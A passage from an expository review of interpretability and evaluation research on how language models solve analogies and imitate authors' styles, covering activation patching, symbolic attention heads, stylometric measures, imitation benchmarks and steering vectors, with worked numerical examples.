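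Lee and colleagues then tried to read out what those positions hold using Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. The second prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "*Persuasion* is to x", with the activation from "Jane Austen" copied in at x. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They found facts about the individual entities about equally often whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but they found the relation much less often when the model had failed.

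This readout is less direct than it looks, because the second prompt names *Persuasion* and the version for *1984* names George Orwell. The model could therefore be working out "author of" afresh from a book and a writer. If so, the gap between solved and failed analogies might only mean that some pairs are harder to label. The blocking experiment avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the important information at "Jane Austen" is the relation or just that she is a novelist.

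### Repairing wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the models' errors by replacing the first pair in a failed analogy with a pair from a solved one that had the same relation, such as another book and its author. When the answer was still wrong, they copied the activation at the second term ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the word "as", which links the two pairs.

| | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
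|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors corrected by patching | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors corrected in all | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The patching percentages apply only to the errors that were left. For Gemma, that gives 38.4 + 0.381 × 61.6 = 61.9.

If a better first pair fixes the answer, the model had probably failed to extract the relation. If the answer improves only when the information is moved to the word "as", the model seems to have had the information but not passed it on. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models have real difficulty applying a relation. People tend to have more trouble finding the relation, and usually apply it easily once they have found it.

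The repairs are causal evidence, and they concern meaning, because nothing in the spelling of *Persuasion* connects it with Jane Austen. But they are rather coarse. The swaps covered only three relations (author, composer and official language). The patching figures come from the best-performing combination of source and target layers, which favours combinations that did well by chance. The patch also moves all the information at the second term, including information about Austen, so it doesn't isolate the relation. Patching in a vector from an unrelated pair would show how often any disturbance at "as" corrects a wrong answer.

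### Matching one story to another

To test longer analogies, Lee and colleagues used 360 story problems. In one analogous pair, one person misses a train but meets a dear friend, and another gets injured but comes back stronger. The model had to choose between an analogous story and a distractor that shared nouns with the original. A problem counted as solved only if the model chose correctly with the candidates in both orders, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Qwen solved 197 problems, Gemma 2 9B solved 219 and Llama 2 solved 150.

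Linear probes on Qwen's attention heads could distinguish analogous pairs of stories from distractor pairs, with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the distractors share nouns with the original story by design, while the analogous stories have few entities in common with it. A probe could therefore do well by detecting repeated nouns, without any information about how the events correspond.

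Their other measure, the mutual alignment score, is more informative. At a given layer, it works like this:

1. Take the activation for each token of the original story and of one candidate, and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine between each token of the original and each token of the candidate.
3. For each token of the original, find the most similar token in the candidate. Then find the token of the original that is most similar to *that* one. If this leads back to the starting token, count a mutual match.
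4. Divide the number of mutual matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

In one of their examples, "water" in one story matched "air" in the other, and "house" matched "lungs". Here is a calculation on that theme, with invented cosines and two added words:

| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| pipe | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| house | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

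"Water" and "air" are each other's best match, and so are "house" and "lungs". "Pipe" is closest to "lungs", but "lungs" is closer to "house", so "pipe" has no mutual match and the score is 2/3.

When Qwen chose the right story, that story consistently scored higher than the distractor, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. When Qwen chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. Shared nouns ought to raise the distractor's score, so they can't easily explain why the right story scored higher when Qwen chose it. But this is only a correlation. The score also counts matching tokens without checking that the relations among them match, which Gentner's theory requires. Two stories could score highly even if water flows into the house in one and air flows out of the lungs in the other.

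### Two organisations with the same structure

With real stories, nobody can list every relation a model might use. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a small system and training transformers on it from scratch. Their entities were bare tokens, but two firms with different staff and the same structure can illustrate the idea. In one, Ann manages Bob, who advises Carl. In the other, Dina manages Emil, who advises Faye. Ann then corresponds to Dina, Bob to Emil and Carl to Faye.

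The training data contained three kinds of fact:

- **Single relations:** "Ann, manages" leads to Bob.
- **Two-step relations:** "Ann, manages, advises" leads to Carl.
- **Correspondences:** "Ann, f" leads to Dina, where f is a special token for "the counterpart in the other set".

Minegishi and colleagues held back some of the two-step facts and some of the correspondences for testing. If "Carl, f" is a held-back correspondence, the network has never seen Carl's counterpart named, so it has to identify Faye from her relations to the others. The default version had ten entities in each set and held back only one of the ten correspondences, but the ability also appeared with 50 entities in each set.

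The standard network had one layer and one attention head. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to answer unseen two-step questions, and only later found unseen counterparts. That last ability was fragile, and often failed to appear when the researchers changed the conditions:

| Condition | Unseen correspondences |
|---|---|
| Only 100 kinds of relation | not learned |
| 90% of correspondences held back | not learned |
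| Many relations missing from each set | not learned |
| Very strong weight decay (a pull towards small weights) | not learned, though mild decay speeded up learning |
| Vectors of only 64 numbers | almost never learned |
| 1,000 kinds of relation | learned, then gradually lost |

The first three failures make sense. If there are few kinds of relation, or many relations are missing, several people in a firm look alike in the data. If nearly all the correspondences are missing, little determines how the two firms line up. Vectors of 128 or 256 numbers worked better than vectors of 512. Deeper networks did badly on the default settings but recovered with a different learning rate. Two-step reasoning still worked with strong weight decay and with missing relations.

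These results complicate Hinton's argument that limited capacity makes networks form shared abstractions. Here a network could fit its training facts without learning the structure the two sets shared. In the run with 1,000 relations, it learned the structure and then lost it as training continued. However, Hinton's argument concerns networks with limited capacity, and a network storing facts about 20 entities may have capacity to spare.

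### Measuring the alignment

When the small network did succeed, its method resembled the word-vector arithmetic of king and queen, except that this time the network did the adding. The attention head copies information about Carl to the position of f. The residual stream adds it to the vector for f, and the sum lies close to the vector for Faye:

target ≈ source + f.

Minegishi and colleagues followed the development of this method with two measures. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between counterparts,

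E = Σ ‖h_s − h_t‖²,

where h_s and h_t are the vectors of a source entity and its counterpart. It is low when counterparts lie close together. Parallelism is the cosine between the step from source to target and the vector for f:

cos(h_t − h_s, h_f).

It is 1 when f points exactly along the step. In an invented two-dimensional example, f = (2, 0) and, for simplicity, only the counterparts move during training.

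| Pair | Source | Counterpart before training | Step before | Counterpart after training | Step after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Dina | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Bob, Emil | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Carl, Faye | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (−4, 0) | (7, 1) | (2, 0) |

Before training, the energy is 25 + 9 + 16 = 50. The cosines with f are 0.6, 0 and −1, so parallelism averages −0.13. After training, the energy is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and every cosine is 1. The network can now find Faye by adding (2, 0) to Carl. (In the paper's formula each pair may count twice, once in each direction, which doubles the energy. For parallelism, the target vector is the one that the network uses to score that entity as an output.)

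The example also shows why energy alone isn't enough. Halving every vector in the untrained arrangement would cut the energy from 50 to 12.5, about as much as training did, but the steps would still point in three different directions. *ICLR* (2025), which studies how models reorganise representations in context and introduced this measure, notes that the energy is zero if every entity has the same vector. Parallelism doesn't depend on vector length, so rescaling can't improve it.

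In the trained network, the energy fell well before the answers improved. Attention from f to the source entity also tended to rise early, while parallelism rose with accuracy. When the network with 1,000 relations lost the ability, its energy rose again.

### The same signs in Gemma 2

To look for this in a real language model, Minegishi and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 a puzzle in its prompt. In simplified notation it reads:

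1 a 2, 1 b 3. 6 a 4, 6 b 7. 1 ~ 6, 3 ~ ?

Entity 1 corresponds to entity 6. Entity 1 has relation b to entity 3, so the counterpart of 3 is 7. The version with 2 billion connections gave 7 a probability of 74 per cent. This success depended on tags that marked each number in the actual prompt as an entity. Without the tags, the probability of 7 dropped to 9 per cent and 6 became the most probable answer.

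In both this model and one with 9 billion connections, the energy between counterparts fell and the probability of 7 rose as the puzzle passed through the later layers. This seemed to be the same change that the small network had gone through over thousands of training steps, except that it happened from layer to layer. Llama models showed the same trend, and so did the larger Gemma on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

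Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is largely correlational and that they have not yet done targeted patching. In Gemma, counterparts might move together because the model has found the answer in some other way and is preparing to output it. The Gemma measurements also cover only the alignment, not whether the model finds the answer by adding a vector.

### A rule with no meaning in it

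Much stronger causal evidence comes from a simpler task. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, are a different team from the one that found attention heads naming a task. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts like this one:

iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe ?

The answer is "ks" because the rule is ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. In the experiment's other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used patterns like these in 1999 to test whether seven-month-old infants could learn rules. The fragments given to the model are random, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. With two examples, the model got 95 per cent right.

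Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

| Heads | Layers | Position | What happens in this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | third item of each example | The second "iac" matches the first. The heads bring over the first one's place in the example, which marks the item as A. The same happens with "ptest". |
| Symbolic induction | middle | end of the prompt | The heads attend to the third items of both examples. Both carry the mark A, so A should come next. |
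| Retrieval | late | end of the prompt | The heads attend to the item in the A place of the unfinished example and copy it: "ks". |

The first stage relies on the fact that an attention head compares one set of vectors to determine which tokens to attend to, but copies information from a different set. The head can therefore detect that two tokens are identical and copy only a position.

### Producing an answer that neither prompt calls for

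To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues paired each prompt with another that had the same answer under the other rule. The partner of the prompt above is:

ilege iac iac
yi ptest ptest
ixe ks ?

This one follows ABB, and its answer is also "ks". They copied the outputs of single attention heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head carries only the literal token, nothing should change, because both prompts lead to "ks". If it carries the rule, the first prompt should now follow ABB, and the answer should move towards "ixe", which is wrong for both of the original prompts. They scored each head by

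s = [L(ixe) − L(ks)] with the patch − [L(ixe) − L(ks)] without it,

where L is the score that the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

A few heads had a clear effect, and they were where the theory predicts, in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same but swapped the two items in the unfinished example, which changed the answer. Patching heads in late layers at the end of the prompt then carried over the answer token itself.

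The model also needed these heads to answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues switched them off one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. They also trained a linear probe to tell A from B in the outputs of the first two kinds of head. On prompts made from entirely different fragments, the probe was right more than 98 per cent of the time.

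The outputs kept some trace of the particular fragments, so they weren't perfectly abstract. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three-stage scheme.

Premise 2 is well supported for this task. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All the models outside the GPT-2 family were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. We would expect this if success required the abstraction, though older and smaller models differ from newer ones in many other ways.

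The rule meets the definition of a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Here the world is the procedure that generated the prompt, and M is its rule, ABA or ABB. A linear probe reads M from the activations. M is learned, because no weighted sum of the input tokens can detect whether two of them are the same when the fragments are new. It is emergent, because the answer "ks" could have come from either rule. The patching shows that it is causal. But this "world" is a list with three columns, so meeting the definition is a much smaller achievement than the phrase "world model" suggests.

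### Ten examples, or none

Examples in the prompt may only need to activate this mechanism if the model already has it after training. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this in three smaller models. Gemma 2 2B was right 17 per cent of the time with one ABA example and 99 per cent of the time with ten. Largely the same attention heads ranked highest as examples were added, but their effects grew by up to eight times.

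Wessel then gave Gemma an unfinished item with no examples and copied in the outputs of 16 attention heads from a prompt with ten examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1 to 56 per cent. Gemma completed the same item with the first token or the second, depending on which rule the copied outputs came from.

Part of that increase may have come from the retrieval heads carrying the answer across, since the ten-example prompt ended with the same unfinished item. A stricter test patched only the symbolic induction heads, from prompts that shared no fragments with the target. Accuracy on ABA then rose from 1 to 23 per cent in Gemma and from 2.5 to 38.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are modest, but the fragments in the answer could not have come from the other prompt. In Qwen 3 4B, the same patch raised ABA accuracy only from 0 to 1 per cent, though it worked better for ABB.

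Yang and colleagues found that a head's score for symbolic induction correlated at 0.86 with its score as a source of function vectors, so largely the same heads perform both roles. Wessel confirmed the link by intervening on Gemma. A function vector scaled up 25 times raised the model's accuracy on ABA without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. With the retrieval heads switched off, accuracy with the same vector was only 13 per cent, so the model needs those heads to apply the rule that the vector supplies.

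The link also raises a doubt, because Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation differ greatly between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The ABA prompts all had the same layout, so "A" might represent something like "the first column of a list like this one". Wessel repeated part of the analysis in Gemma on letter strings, such as a b c becoming a b d. The leading heads in the middle and late stages were the same as for ABA, but different heads did most of the early computation.

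### From sameness to meaning

To follow ABA, a model only has to detect that two tokens are identical. Most interesting analogies use other kinds of relation, such as the one between *Persuasion* and Jane Austen. Yang and colleagues therefore tried their method on synonyms and antonyms too. "Idle" is a synonym of "lazy" and an antonym of "energetic", so two prompts can again have the same answer under different relations. If a patch carries the synonym relation into the antonym prompt, the model should answer "active" for "energetic".

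The same three stages appeared in roughly the same order, which is causal evidence for a relation based on meaning. But the individual heads were not shared in the same way. Symbolic induction heads' scores on ABA and ABB correlated at 0.54, so many of the same heads served both rules. Their scores on synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that mattered for one tended not to matter for the other. This looks more like a specialised mechanism for each relation than a general one for handling symbols.

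The last stage also needs more than copying, because the answer may not be in the prompt, as "Ks" is but "active" is not. In the letter-string task, Yang and colleagues found that the model seems to retrieve the old letter first. Later layers then turn it into the next letter of the alphabet, using the small networks that work on each position separately. The three stages can bring the relation and the item to the right place, but the knowledge of which letter follows which is stored elsewhere. Applying "author of" to *1984* would presumably need a similar step to look up Orwell.

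### One process or several?

The three lines of work differ both in the kind of relation and in how firmly they tie the mechanism to the answer:

| Study | What connects the two cases | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | meaning: facts such as authorship | moderate: blocking, swapping and patching change answers, but none isolates the relation |
| Minegishi and colleagues | an entity's place among arbitrary relations | little: the measures mostly change together with accuracy |
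| Yang and colleagues | mainly sameness of tokens, with tests on letters and word meanings | strong for ABA and ABB; less uniform for word meanings |

The mechanisms that Yang, Lee, and Minegishi and colleagues describe could still be parts of one process. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests a general pattern for larger models, in which early layers gather evidence from the examples, the model pools this evidence into a task vector, and later layers use that vector to process the new input. Yang's three stages fit this pattern closely. Lee's findings fit it broadly, since the relation forms at "Jane Austen" and passes to the end of the prompt, partly through "as". The addition that Minegishi and colleagues describe could be one way the model carries out the final step.

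These findings don't fully match, though. In the invented system, the token f specifies which mapping to apply, so in most of the experiments the network doesn't have to work out the relation. In a variant without f, the ability still appeared but levelled off at a lower accuracy. Adding a fixed vector also can't fully explain two-way relations such as antonymy. Finally, Yang's abstraction heads are in early layers, while the information at "Jane Austen" matters most in the middle and upper ones. Retrieving real facts may take more layers than matching identical tokens.

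Researchers could find a model's symbolic induction heads using ABA prompts, then switch them off while the model completes analogies about authors and composers. If the model could still name Orwell as the author of *1984* when asked directly, but could no longer complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", that would be strong evidence that the same heads carry both abstract patterns like ABA and factual relations like authorship.

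## How well do language models write in another author's style?

Premise 1 is that models succeed on cases they have not seen, and the results on analogies can't establish that for style. Success is also harder to score for style than for analogies, because there is no real Jane Austen description of a bad phone signal to compare with an imitation. Researchers instead measure how closely an imitation resembles the author's real writing, but two texts can resemble each other for reasons other than style.

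### Counting small words

The best-known measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002. It compares how often texts use the most frequent words. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) notes that these are mainly function words, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. Writers need these words whatever the topic and seldom think about them.

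"The" is so common that it would swamp the other words if Delta compared raw rates. Delta therefore converts each rate into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a reference collection. For m words, the distance between a text Q and an author A is

Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|,

and the candidate with the lowest Δ is the likeliest author. In this invented example, a model has tried to imitate author A, who is fond of "but". The rates are per thousand words.

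| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Author A | Author B | Imitation of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (10) | 50, z = −1 | 70, z = 1 | 65, z = 0.5 |
| of | 30 (5) | 25, z = −1 | 35, z = 1 | 35, z = 1 |
| but | 5 (2) | 9, z = 2 | 4, z = −0.5 | 8, z = 1.5 |

The distance to A is (1.5 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = 1.33, and the distance to B is (0.5 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0.83, so Delta attributes the text to B. The model has copied A's most noticeable habit but not the two that few readers would notice. Real applications compare far more words, often hundreds.

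Delta scores can reflect genre and shared passages as well as style. Letters contain more uses of "I" and "you" than treatises, whoever writes them, so *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) recommends comparing texts of the same genre. In that study, the material Luke's gospel shares with Matthew's and Mark's clearly affected the scores. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) retested the well-known link between J. K. Rowling and the crime novels she published as Robert Galbraith, and found that some forms of Delta worked and others gave uncertain results.

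### Trained judges and human ones

Other measures learn from examples which features to use. An authorship attribution model trains on texts by a fixed list of authors and picks the most likely author of a new text. It always picks someone on the list, so an imitation can count as a success without being very close to the target's style, as long as it is closer to the target's style than to any other listed author's. An authorship verification model predicts whether two texts have the same author. A style embedding turns each text into a vector so that texts by the same person are usually close together. Researchers then choose a distance below which two texts count as having the same author.

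All three can rely on anything that distinguishes one writer from another, including topic. If only one journalist in a collection covers copper mining, a model can identify her articles without learning anything about her prose. Human readers can judge tone and voice, which word counts mostly miss, but they may prefer a better-written text to one that is closer to the author's style.

### A famous name

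Leaving aside steering vectors, there are three common ways to get a language model to imitate an author. A user can name the author, put samples of the author's writing in the prompt, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on the author's works.

A model's ability to imitate a famous author when given only the author's name is weak evidence of abstraction. Its training data probably includes many parodies of Shakespeare and Ernest Hemingway as well as their own works, and it can reuse the parodists' techniques without representing what each author's own texts have in common.

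*Beyond the surface* (2025) compared short stories that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote in its usual manner with stories it wrote in the styles of Hemingway and Mary Shelley. When it imitated Hemingway, its average sentence shortened from 15.0 words to 13.5, close to the 14.2 of *The Old Man and the Sea*. But Hemingway also repeats words often, and a thousand words of that novel contain only about 346 different ones. GPT-4o's vocabulary became less like his, rising from about 440 different words per thousand in its usual stories to 478 in its Hemingway stories. The figure was 427 when the prompt included a 15,000-word excerpt from the novel. Short sentences are the first thing most people mention about Hemingway, so GPT-4o may have relied more on common descriptions of his style than on the way he actually wrote.

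Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Classifiers could easily tell the imitations from the originals, even with only eight features. The most useful feature was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which varied less among the imitations than among the human texts. The imitations also had a narrow vocabulary. Claude's 300 Whitman poems contain roughly 3,300 different words, compared with about 7,400 in 300 real ones of similar total length.

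However, this test checks whether a text is genuine, not whether it resembles Whitman more than Wordsworth. A poem might have Whitman's syntax and still be recognizable as an imitation because of its small vocabulary. Comparing the models with professional human imitators would be fairer. *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability* (2025) made this comparison for a twentieth-century Romanian author and found the models' pastiches fairly good but not as good as a professional writer's.

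Newer models can imitate some much less famous people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment.

| Rated the account as familiar? | Could identify its real comments? | Accounts | Named the target from at least one imitation |
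|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 166 | 45% |
| yes | no | 219 | 4% |
| no | yes | 31 | 16% |
| no | no | 149 | 0% |

Imitation from a name therefore seems to depend heavily on what the model has already learned about the person. But because Opus 5.5 was both writer and judge, the 45 per cent may partly measure how consistently it represents each user. It also chose the subjects of the comments, which can reveal a writer. Desai and colleagues ran a separate test on 34 recent research papers. When they gave Opus 5.5 five topic keywords and asked who works on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12 per cent of the time. This rose to 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and to 76 per cent when it had the full text and had to name the author.

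### Four hundred strangers

Imitating an unknown writer whose work appears only in the prompt is a better test than imitating a famous one, because remembered text is little help. The model has to find the style in the samples and apply it to new content. Analogy problems that use a scrambled alphabet are a better test of analogy-making for the same reason.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and blogs. The researchers gave each model five texts by one writer and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth in that writer's style. The six models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each produced about 40,000 imitations. Four also wrote from the summaries alone.

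The table uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as the example and shows how often an attribution model ranked the right author among its top five. Random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time for news, 3 per cent for emails and 5 per cent for the rest.

| Type of text | Genuine text | Imitation with five samples | Text written without samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
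| Reddit | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |

The last column shows that the samples added little to the imitations of news articles, which look almost perfect. Journalists tend to have their own topics, and the summary tells the model the topic, so Gemini could imitate a journalist without seeing samples of the journalist's writing. The verification models also relied on topic, and accepted 93 to 94 per cent of the news articles written without samples as the journalist's own work.

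The gain from adding samples is better evidence of imitation. It was about 4 percentage points for news, 16 for Reddit, 25 for blogs and 31 for emails. Some of the gain may still come from content, such as colleagues' names or a habitual sign-off in emails. Even with samples, Gemini's blog and Reddit imitations scored less than half as well as genuine texts. Giving models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

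Sample length also affects the measures. On a subset of the Reddit posts, Wang and colleagues replaced random samples with samples about as long as the text to be written. The share of imitations that an AI detector classed as human rose from 11 to 52 per cent, but the share that a separate style model placed closest to the right author fell from 72 to 57 per cent. The style model compares explicit features, such as word categories and syntactic patterns.

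The measures also give conflicting results. On a subset of the blogs, the style model matched 83 per cent of imitations to the right author, about the same as for genuine posts, but the verification models accepted only 19 per cent. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether language models appear to imitate these bloggers very well or very poorly.

### Copying in place of style

Samples in the prompt create another problem, because a model can copy from them. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) checked for this in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, which tested six models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers and gave each model three reviews by one of them. The model then had to write a new review in the same style, about a product from a category that the three reviews did not cover.

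Gupta and Ishihara used a style embedding to measure how well imitations succeeded. The average distance between two human reviews was 0.20 when the same person wrote both and 0.37 when different people did. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples was below 0.26. The researchers had picked unusually consistent reviewers, so any two genuine reviews by the same reviewer would have passed.

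They used a simple prompt and a more detailed one that forbade copying, and counted the sentences in the imitations that exactly matched one in the samples:

| Model | Imitations that passed | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
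| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead comes largely from copying. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". The embedding does not distinguish between learning a person's habits and copying their sentences, so Gemini's 32.5 per cent is not a measure of style transfer. Imitations by the models other than Gemini and Claude were on average 0.45 to 0.53 from their targets, further than two unrelated reviewers usually are from each other.

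Some repetition is normal, though, because people have favourite phrases that are part of their style. When the researchers compared one half of each reviewer's genuine reviews with the other half, they found 58 exact matches in total. Most of the models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. A prompt that forbids copying may therefore also make the imitation less faithful.

The large distances may partly reflect the models' own habits. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers that could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart by their words about 87 per cent of the time. The most useful words included "don't", "I've" and "you're", each listed twice, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. If typography also affects the embedding, a model could fail for using the wrong apostrophe even if it matched the reviewer's tone exactly.

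Neither Wang's study nor this one tested people on the same imitations, so the low scores don't show that models are worse at this than people. The models tested are also out of date. Scores on scrambled-alphabet problems rose greatly between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, and scores on style imitation may have risen too.

### Do imitations satisfy verification systems?

Gupta and Ishihara describe conflicting results on whether language models can convincingly imitate a particular author. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o's imitations failed to pass as the target author's work with several kinds of prompt. But Alperin and colleagues reported in 2025 that impersonation with open models succeeded up to 78 per cent of the time.

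The 78 per cent figure is the highest success rate from deliberate attacks on verification systems, whereas the GPT-4o texts came from fairly simple prompting. Ordinary imitation matters more for premise 1, because a text can pass a particular verification system without resembling the author's writing in any way a reader would recognise.

The GPT-4o study also seems to conflict with Wang's, in which verification models accepted at least 94 per cent of the news and email imitations made with samples. The results may differ because Wang's models wrote from a summary of the target's own text, so the imitation and the original shared a topic. In the GPT-4o study, every imitation within a data set was a rewrite of the same text, which was written by someone other than the target. The topic therefore could not favour one target over another, and the task was style transfer in the strict sense.

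### Training on an author's books

Fine-tuning produces much better results, at least according to readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of a real passage. In a second round, GPT-4o wrote the AI passages after being fine-tuned separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

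Readers compared an AI passage with a human one without knowing which was which. When they judged style, they also saw the author's real passage. This is how often they chose the AI:

| How the AI learned the style | Style, trained writers | Style, general readers | Quality, trained writers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the prompt | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

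The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. For example, the trained writers' 74 per cent appears as 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74/0.26, or about 2.8) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35). The percentages in the first row come from the published ratios by the same arithmetic.

The trained writers agreed moderately well about style. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.58 in the first round and 0.54 in the second. General readers scored only 0.10 and 0.26, so their 51 per cent in the first round may be due more to differing tastes than to the two imitations being equally good.

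Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing GPT-4o's own style. A detector identified 97 per cent of the first-round passages as AI-generated, but only 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned models. Clichés had been one sign of AI writing. The size of an author's collected works made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the imitation, as we would expect if a modest amount of text were enough to remove GPT-4o's habits. But general readers had not preferred the human passages for style in the first round, and they chose the AI passages 80 per cent of the time in the second. That change is hard to explain unless the fine-tuned models also came closer to the authors' styles.

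Memorised text is a further complication. Chakrabarty and colleagues left the real passages out of the fine-tuning data, and their check found no verbatim copying from that data. Their imitations overlapped with the real passages about as much as Wang's did with the originals they were based on. However, the books may have been in GPT-4o's training data before fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning on novels made models reproduce between 2.5 and more than 15 times as much of the test books' text as ordinary GPT-4o did. This happened even when the fine-tuning used only Haruki Murakami's novels and the test books were by other authors. Fine-tuning can therefore bring back text that a model learned earlier, and a check for copied passages could miss short characteristic phrases.

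The readers' judgments are the best evidence that a model can imitate an author convincingly, but they are hard to use in support of premise 1 because, although the passages were new, the authors were about as familiar to the model as they could be. With unfamiliar authors, samples in the prompt bring the writing closer to the author's style, but most imitations still fail the stricter tests. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore weaker for style than for letter strings.

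## What inside a model sets the style of its writing?

A language model could imitate an author convincingly by using an internal representation of the author's habits, or by combining stock effects and partly memorized phrases. To distinguish between these, researchers look for activations that correlate with a style and then change those activations. Most of this work uses steering vectors, and much of it studies simpler qualities than authorship, such as cheerfulness or formality.

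### Adding a style by arithmetic

The basic method comes from Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. They built steering vectors for an early open model, Alpaca-7B, by subtracting its average activations on contrasting texts from those on texts in the target style. They called the difference a style vector, v, and added it at a strength λ (lambda) while the model wrote. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 numbers per layer, but three invented ones are enough to show the calculation:

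| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| Shakespearean, first sample | (4, 1, 3) |
| Shakespearean, second sample | (6, 3, 1) |
| Modern, first sample | (1, 3, 0) |
| Modern, second sample | (3, 1, 0) |

The averages are (5, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0), so v = (3, 0, 2). If the model's activations are (1, 5, 0) and λ is 0.5, steering changes them to (2.5, 5, 1).

The second number varies from text to text but has the same average in both styles, so it drops out. Suppose the third number tracks talk of kings, which is common in Shakespeare's plays. The vector will then push the model towards mentioning kings as well as towards using "thou". Konen and colleagues had some protection against this because their Shakespearean sentences came with modern translations, so both averages covered the same subjects. Their restaurant reviews and emotional Reddit comments had no such pairing.

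Probes on Alpaca's activations distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones almost perfectly in layers 18 to 20, where steering also worked best. Steering changed the answers to open questions such as "How do you define art?" but did not notably change the answers to factual ones.

Konen and colleagues relied on automatic classifiers to judge the results, but members of the same group later used human raters. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Their 190 participants rated how strongly each text expressed each emotion on a scale from 0 to 7.

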